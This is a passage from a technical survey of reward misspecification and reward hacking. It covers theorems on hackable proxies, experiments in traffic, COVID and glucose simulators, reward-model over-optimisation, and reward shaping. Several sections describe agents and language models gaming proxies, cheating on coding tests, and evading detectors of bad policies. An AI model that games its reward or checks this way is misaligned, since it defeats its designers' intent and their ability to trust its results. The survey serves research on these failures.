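| 7 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table, while the true value rises to 4.5 and then falls to 3.2. Moving the last unit from safety to speed adds 0.16 to the proxy and subtracts 0.84 from the true value. Both values rise early in training, which would encourage the designer to trust the proxy. If the robot had started with an even split, optimising the proxy would have lowered the true value from the first step.

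Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about incomplete proxies. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an agent optimises a proxy that omits at least one. If the agent settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because any amount left over could still be traded for more of something in the proxy.

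That outcome may be harmless. If the robot's true value were s + m, every split of the ten units would be worth 10, and neglecting safety would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that harm is guaranteed exactly when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, like the square roots above. When it holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the robot example, safety can't go below zero, so the true value stops falling at 3.2.

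They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

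Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first forbids the agent to change any attribute that the proxy omits, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot that starts with s = 1 and m = 9 already uses all ten units, so it could not improve under this rule. It is also hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is for the designer to keep changing the proxy. At s = 1, an extra unit of effort is worth three times as much spent on speed as on safety, so the designer should reward speed. At s = 5 the two are worth the same, and the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves the true value if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If the agent may waste resources, the policy with the best worst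 case is to switch it off immediately. Their proof also assumes that the designer can tell which attributes currently matter most, which is often difficult.

Listing every attribute doesn't guarantee a good proxy either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which maximising the proxy still ends in catastrophe. Bad weights alone can cause a milder loss. If the delivery robot maximised 10√s + √m, it would allocate 9.9 units to speed and 0.1 to safety, and the true value would fall from 4.0 to 3.5.

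### Which proxies are safe for any search

These results concern particular kinds of mistake in the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is safe regardless of how the search moves through the possible policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

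J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if no switch between policies can raise the proxy return and lower the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to policies that differ in true return.

Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. On this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The theorem holds for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, in every environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent can reach every state.

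Suppose that an agent chooses once between three options with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and that the proxy gives them 3, 2 and 0. The proxy puts the options in the right order, but it can still misrank agents that choose at random. An agent that always takes the middle option has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 2. An agent that tosses a coin between the best and worst options has an average return of 1.5 on both measures. Moving from the second agent to the first therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true return. To be equivalent, a proxy must also get the relative spacing of the rewards right. Rewards of 7, 3 and 1 would work, because each is twice the true reward plus one. One form of reward shaping also produces an equivalent proxy, by adding rewards that leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

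The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. The return adds up the reward for each state and action, multiplied by the policy's visit count, which is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the return from any reward function has straight contour lines. When the contours for two reward functions cross, moving in some directions raises one return and lowers the other. The only exceptions are when the contours are parallel and both returns rise in the same direction, or when one return is the same for every policy.

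The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. That includes the set of policies that score close to the maximum and the set of nearly deterministic ones, so a designer can't avoid the problem by considering only good policies.

A finite set of policies is different, because there may be no policy inside the wedge. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each. The proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and the two rewards never rank a pair of them in opposite orders. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on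 the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies always has an imperfect but unhackable proxy, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof needs an extra condition, that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the true reward until it reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the pair must tie, and the reward at that point is unhackable because ties are allowed. If the visit counts do lie on one line, a return can only rise, fall or stay level from one end to the other, so any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders.

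A proxy that is safe in a finite set can become hackable if the true rewards change. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is then unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true reward 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true reward 3). A designer who doesn't know the true rewards precisely can't tell whether the proxy is hackable.

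*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from wrong rewards to simulators that have the correct reward but get the consequences of actions wrong. This covers many environment exploits, such as the Doom controller stopping the fireballs. Some pair of policies then ranks in opposite orders in the simulator and in reality, which is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Unlike with wrong rewards, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a safe alternative. The paper does find a safe horizon, meaning that if the agent discounts the future heavily enough, such reversals can't exceed a chosen size, because the simulator's errors have little time to build up.

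### Why true reward can rise and then fall

In practice, optimising a hackable proxy often helps for a while. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with the same map of visit counts. In a finite world, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. The proxy rises fastest in one direction and the true reward in another. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a search that starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until it hits a face. It then has to move along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

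Suppose the proxy rises fastest straight up the page, and the true reward rises fastest 53 degrees to the right of that. Moving one unit straight up adds 1 to the proxy and 0.6 to the true reward. The search then hits a wall that runs 53 degrees to the left of straight up. Each unit moved up along the wall still adds 0.6 to the proxy, but it lowers the true reward by 0.28.

The proxy's gain per unit of movement dropped from 1 to 0.6 at the wall, and Karwowski and colleagues use this kind of drop as a warning to stop. The designer first chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, sin 53° is 0.8, so the search stops at the wall because 0.6 is below the threshold. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 30°, the threshold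 would be 0.5 and the search would continue. This is safe because every reward within 30° of the proxy still rises along this wall.

The experiments testing the theory used small grid worlds, randomly generated worlds and branching trees. In each world, blending two randomly drawn reward functions gave proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It stops as soon as any plausible true reward would start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

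The 19.3 per cent rate comes from random rewards in tiny worlds, and designers don't choose their proxies at random. The stopping rule also depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Measuring movement also means estimating visit counts, which is slow and noisy in a large world.

### How often a search meets the bad cases

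The main objection to the impossibility theorem is that it shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not how likely a search is to move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless pairs. An agent learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy return and a very high true return. It doesn't matter that the proxy steers training away from that policy, because training would never have come across it.

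*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also observes that knowing a proxy is hackable doesn't tell us whether training will produce a good or bad policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true return that any policy could have from the gap a particular search finds, which also depends on the search method and budget.

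Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that Skalse's standard is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones, since almost every proxy fails it. They start instead from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

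Their example is self-driving cars that help to regulate traffic. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. People almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so the correlation under human driving gave no information about the effects of doing so.

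Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true return:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its rewards. χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. It is 0 if the visits are the same, and 99 if the new policy always does one thing that the base policy did 1 per cent of the time.

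*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a chatbot with three possible answers to show how the limit works. The proxy mixes each answer's true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third. The last two columns show the results of Laidlaw's formula for a chatbot that always gives the same answer.

| Answer | Share under the base policy | True quality | Proxy | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change |
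|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | at least +0.5 | +1.0 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | no better than −1.7 guaranteed | −0.9 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | no better than −2.4 guaranteed | −2.2 |

The correlation between proxy and quality under the base policy is 0.88, which most designers would be happy with. Yet C, the worst answer, has the highest proxy score, and the base policy gives it too rarely to affect the correlation much. The formula guarantees an improvement from switching to A, which the base policy already gives about half the time, but guarantees nothing useful about C. This suggests optimising the proxy while penalising departures from the base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their work by training against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated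 with the true reward, instead of a single fixed one.

The definition depends heavily on the choice of base policy. Compared with a human player, the CoastRunners boat was clearly hacking. Evolutionary searches usually start from random controllers, which achieve almost nothing, so a robot that weaves along a corridor or clings to its walls would count as an improvement over them. A designer also needs a base policy that covers the relevant behaviour, and for a new task there may not be one.

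*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses how the result depends on the strength of the search. In its model, a proxy carries a limited amount of information about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one that ignores it. But if the agent's capability is limited enough, some proxy always makes it useful. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The robot with ten units of effort fits this law, since it did well as long as it shifted its effort only part of the way towards speed.

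A proxy can also do damage without hacking. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the best answer still gets the highest proxy score, but a bad answer that the learner already often gives gets a middling score. Suppose the learner's average score is 0.3, the bad answer scores 0.6 and the best scores 1. Because 0.6 is above average, training can make the bad answer more common at first, and the learner may stall there for a long time before finding the best one. A theorem about the policy with the highest proxy return would not cover this delay, because that policy gives the best answer.

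## Controlled experiments on misspecified objectives

Theorems establish when a proxy can fail, but researchers have to train agents to measure how badly proxies do fail and what makes the failure worse. In most of these experiments, researchers define a true reward, which the agent never sees, and a proxy, which it trains on. They then change one factor at a time, such as the size of the agent's network, and record both scores. If the proxy score rises while the true reward falls, the change has made the agent hack the proxy, and the size of the fall measures how badly the proxy failed.

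### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among others that drive like people, on a highway with a merging ramp or a bottleneck. In the COVID simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightens, loosens or maintains social-distancing rules each day. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulator, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

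Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks and sorted them into three classes:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures the quantity in too small an area, such as one stretch of road.

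They first varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Class | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
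| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | – |
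| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies failed, including one of the four with wrong weights and three of the four that substituted a different quantity. These are too few cases to rank the classes, but they fit the idea that leaving something out is worse than weighting it badly.

Rewarding average speed caused the blocked on-ramps described earlier. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their own car on the ramp. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and that letting one more car merge slows everyone to 28. Leaving that car stationary on the ramp gives a higher average speed, 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. With only 10 cars on the highway and the same speeds, stopping gives 27.3, so merging is better. The same formula can therefore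 be safe in light traffic and harmful in heavy traffic.

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. They matter because a designer who tested only small networks would have seen an agent that merged as intended, and no trend that predicted the change.

The other failures are more debatable. In the COVID simulator, the larger networks brought in restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. They scored lower on the true reward because they imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of illness, which Pan and colleagues count as a political cost. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger networks.

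In Riverraid, penalising shooting did no harm. Larger networks flew better, survived longer, and collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which kept it alive without shooting.

The researchers also varied three other things that make an agent more capable. With longer training on the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell, although larger networks had not made it fall. When traffic agents could control acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward dropped. More COVID testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered its true reward. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when the agent was hacking, so a correlation check would not have caught the hacking.

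Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could spot the bad policies without seeing the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy, a fairly small network known to behave acceptably. The program gave each unknown policy a suspicion score based on how differently it and the trusted policy would act in the same situations. The test set had 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. A useful detector scores a problematic policy above an acceptable one in more than 50 per cent of pairs, the rate that guessing achieves.

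Across five tasks, three versions of the detector scored between 45 and 89 per cent, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the COVID task, one version ranked 19 of the 42 pairs correctly and another ranked 37. Nobody could have known beforehand which version to use. Pan and colleagues also point out that an agent trained against a detector can learn to evade it.

### Whether stronger agents hack more

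Later experiments with language models complicate the finding that more capable agents do worse. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and a set of tests to pass, then scores the finished program on hidden tests. Strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weak models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose, although even the strongest models had one.

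The likely reason, as with Minecraft and CoastRunners, is that skill helps only if the intended behaviour also earns the best score. A program that meets the specification passes both sets of tests, but in the traffic simulator the highest average speed comes from stranding a car.

Two other studies fit this account. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied one property of a game at a time for five language models, and found that most models hacked more as the task got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking without eliminating it. Models that kept a memory between games tended to hack again once they had done it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward of small models during reinforcement learning. In two models, cheating began around when the true reward stopped improving, and in two others, around when it dropped. This timing fits the idea that models cheat once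 honest work stops raising their reward, but it doesn't show which caused which.

A hack can also require skill. The *Countdown-Code* models cheated less on a harder set of programming problems, which the researchers think were also harder to hack. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold for hacking in its environment, a result closer to the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues reported. Models did not visibly hack until they could also reason, when probed, about what the checker would accept and how to exploit it.

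### Over-optimising a learned reward

The proxies in Pan and colleagues' study were formulas. Chatbot developers often use a reward model instead, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Measuring how far such a proxy drifts from human judgment would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against a smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

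They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the small model picks its favourite. To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the chatbot's answers have the same probabilities as at the start and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Writing d for its square root, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

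best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The table uses α = 1 and two illustrative values of β.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
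| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the larger β, choosing from 1,000 answers is slightly worse than choosing from 100, and choosing from 60,000 is worse than choosing from 10. With the smaller β, the gain is still rising at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, so it successfully predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

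With the chatbot and the amount of training data held fixed, β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But size doesn't make up for other differences between models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of a good answer and an answer designed to exploit the scorer. The models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs on average, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several with 3 or 8 billion on most kinds of attack.

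The size of the chatbot mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Both over-optimised by about the same amount and peaked at nearly the same distance. This differs from Pan and colleagues' results, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

More training data also helped, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each choose among up to 8,192 answers to new questions. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, that the gain can grow no faster than roughly

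√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. A developer who keeps optimising without collecting more data therefore hits a ceiling, and the ceiling rises very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for a line in log M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. The first two results are too close to tell those forms apart, but √log M fits better for the larger proxies when the labels are free of noise. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with random errors in a third of the labels.

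These are the best gains each proxy allows, which the researchers found by checking the gold score at every n and choosing the highest. A developer who can't see the gold score has to guess where to stop.

### Updating the proxy during the search

One response is to collect new labels during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Four stages would add 1.39βd and sixteen 2.77βd, so each additional stage adds less than the one before. They assumed that α and β stay constant across stages and didn't test the prediction.

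Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, show how a proxy can mislead search when it isn't updated. Using published measurements of green fluorescent protein, they trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, then froze it and used it to guide a search for brighter ones. As the search moved away from the natural sequence, the proxy's score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The proxy was making predictions about proteins unlike any in its training data. The Doom controller exploited the same problem in its learned simulator.

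Their remedy is a system, also called Janus, that evolves the proxies along with the solutions. A language model writes proxy evaluators as short programs, for example with equations for how a battery wears out. The system fits them to the real results so far and uses them to choose which candidates get a real test. Only a candidate that has passed a real test can join the population or become the new best, so if the proxies overrate a candidate, the search wastes one test. The system also sends some unranked candidates for testing, in case every proxy is wrong about them.

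Liu and colleagues tested this on five design problems other than the protein, comparing it with an ordinary search that had no proxy and sent every candidate for a real test. The table shows how many real tests each search needed to reach 99 per cent of the ordinary search's final improvement.

| Problem | Search without a proxy | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a computer network | 222 | 100 |
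| Sending two wavelengths of light to different outputs | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving is 59 per cent, which shows that a proxy can reduce the number of real tests if a real test still decides the final result. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of updating the proxy. A better comparison is with a version of Janus that stopped evolving new evaluators. Its final improvement was 13 per cent lower on the network problem and 34 per cent lower on the light problem, with wide variation between runs. The evolved evaluators also ranked later candidates better than the original ones did on all three problems where Liu and colleagues checked.

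### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another response is to limit how far the search can go by penalizing departures from a base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, on a chatbot with a gold reward model, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

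The experiments compared two penalties. One applies when the agent chooses a different action from the base policy in the same situation, and the other applies when the situations it reaches and the actions it takes differ overall from the base policy's. In the glucose simulator, the proxy favours saving money on insulin, so an agent can give slightly less than the base policy at each step. This looks like a small change, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

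The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
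| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up performing far worse than its base policy. The penalty on situations prevented this in every task. In the traffic and glucose simulators, it closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the COVID simulator it closed 11 per cent. An agent that stays near a mediocre policy can't learn a very different and much better one.

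These figures are also for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they had the true reward. Their theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer would have to estimate.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports better worst-case returns than this method across five environments. Its method trains against the worst of the plausible rewards, so an advantage on that measure is expected. More persuasively, its average rewards were higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations.

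### Stopping early

Stopping sooner is the simplest way to limit a search. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues, described earlier, can give up a lot of reward to avoid a fall in the true reward. It gave up less when the proxy was known to be close to the true reward, and they conclude that the method is best suited to situations where avoiding a fall is essential.

A penalty may sometimes have the same effect as stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the proxy score rose for a given distance from the original chatbot, but the gold score didn't. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same gold-score curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the usual KL penalty reached 16.81 and a χ² penalty 16.94. The standard deviation for the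 KL runs was 0.27, so it isn't clear that the choice of penalty made a difference.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report that their set of remedies cut hacking by up to 54.6 per cent and lowered performance by 9.1 per cent. They ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments, but experts labelled only 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes. The rest counted as hacking if three of the researchers' six detectors agreed, a method the researchers acknowledge is circular. Two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, so a designer without a true reward could not use them.

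### Where the true reward comes from

All of these experiments need a true reward that a computer can calculate quickly enough to run thousands of times. That excludes the goals that cause designers the most trouble, such as walking well, which people can recognise but can't write down as a formula.

Even the true rewards in these experiments are debatable. In Pan and colleagues' version of the glucose task, the true reward is the cost of treatment to a patient who can't easily afford it, and the proxy is health risk. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that favours saving money. An agent that kept the patient healthy at great expense would count as reward hacking in the first study and as a success in the second.

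Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chatbot could also hack their gold reward model, so they didn't train one directly on it. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out labeling errors, as when people choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. The "real" tests in Janus are simulations too. Janus scores a battery by simulating 30 charging cycles and using a formula to predict its lifespan from them, while testing a physical battery takes about four days.

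The experimenters also chose the proxies. Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty ones, Karwowski and colleagues blended random reward functions, and Shihab and colleagues designed three of their environments to provoke hacking. The share of proxies that failed in these studies therefore doesn't show how often an engineer's honest attempt at writing an objective would fail. An engineer who saw the traffic agent park on the ramp would presumably change the formula and train again, but none of these experiments includes that step.

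## Reward shaping: the theorem and its tests

Most of the proxies in those experiments replaced the true reward. Reward shaping keeps the true reward and adds smaller ones along the way, but an agent can still learn to pursue the added rewards instead of the true one.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments. In those experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. When the goal is far off, about half of each circle leads closer to it, so the agent gained reward on every lap and lost none on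 the half that led away.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in a soccer robot that was rewarded mainly for scoring goals, with an extra reward for getting the ball. The robot learned to vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle example, but the mechanism is the same as when the StarCraft agents let enemy shields grow back.

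Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed both cases in 1999, in a paper that worked out which added rewards are safe.

### A bonus for every step closer

Suppose an agent stands 5 steps from a goal worth 10, γ is 0.99, and every step closer earns a bonus of 1. Walking to the goal earns 4.9 in bonuses and 9.6 for the goal after discounting, or 14.5 in total. Stepping closer and back again forever earns 1 on every other step, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50, after discounting. The goal would have to be worth more than 47 for walking straight to it to earn more than stepping back and forth.

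Whether the bonus does harm depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, stepping back and forth is worth only 5.3 and walking to the goal is worth 10.7, so the bonus does no harm. A designer who tested it at a low γ and then raised γ would get a very different result from the same reward function.

The bonus fails because stepping back is free. Ng, Harada and Russell's solution charges for it, by exactly the right amount.

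### Rewarding changes in potential

Their method starts with a potential function, Φ, which gives every state a score. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this reward on top of the original one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, nearly all of these rewards cancel. For three steps, starting in s₀ and ending in s₃, the discounted sum is

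(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. The sum telescopes, so however long the episode is, only the potentials of its first and last states remain.

If the potential of the last state is zero, the whole sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, not on its choices. In an episode that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as the power of γ grows, provided that the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

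The same argument works from the middle of an episode. In any state s, shaping changes every action's expected return by −Φ(s), so the ranking of actions does not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which is useful because learners rarely find an exactly optimal policy.

The table applies this to the agent 5 steps from its goal, with minus the distance as the potential.

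| Behaviour | Goal reward only | Bonus of 1 per step closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Steps to and fro for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stands still for ever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

All three behaviours earn exactly 5 from potential-based shaping, so their returns differ only by the goal reward, the same 9.6 as in the first column. The agent still gets guidance at each step, even before it has ever reached the goal. Its first step closer earns 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04, and stepping back from there earns −0.95.

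### Where the episode ends

The potential of the last state does not cancel. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.99, the shaped agent receives 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for entering the first and 990 for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward.

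Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves the problem. The last shaping reward then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero instead, but that only moves the problem one step back, to the states from which the agent enters the final states.

Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that stop at a time limit. This is awkward because a state's potential must be zero in an episode that stops there, but not in one that passes through it. Ignoring the time limit causes only a small error when episodes are long. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the error is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

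### Whether other forms are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward depends on the state, the action and the next state but can't be written as a difference of potentials, then there is some task, with its own transition rules and original reward, in which adding it makes the agent prefer a policy that wasn't best before. So if a designer knows nothing about the task, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

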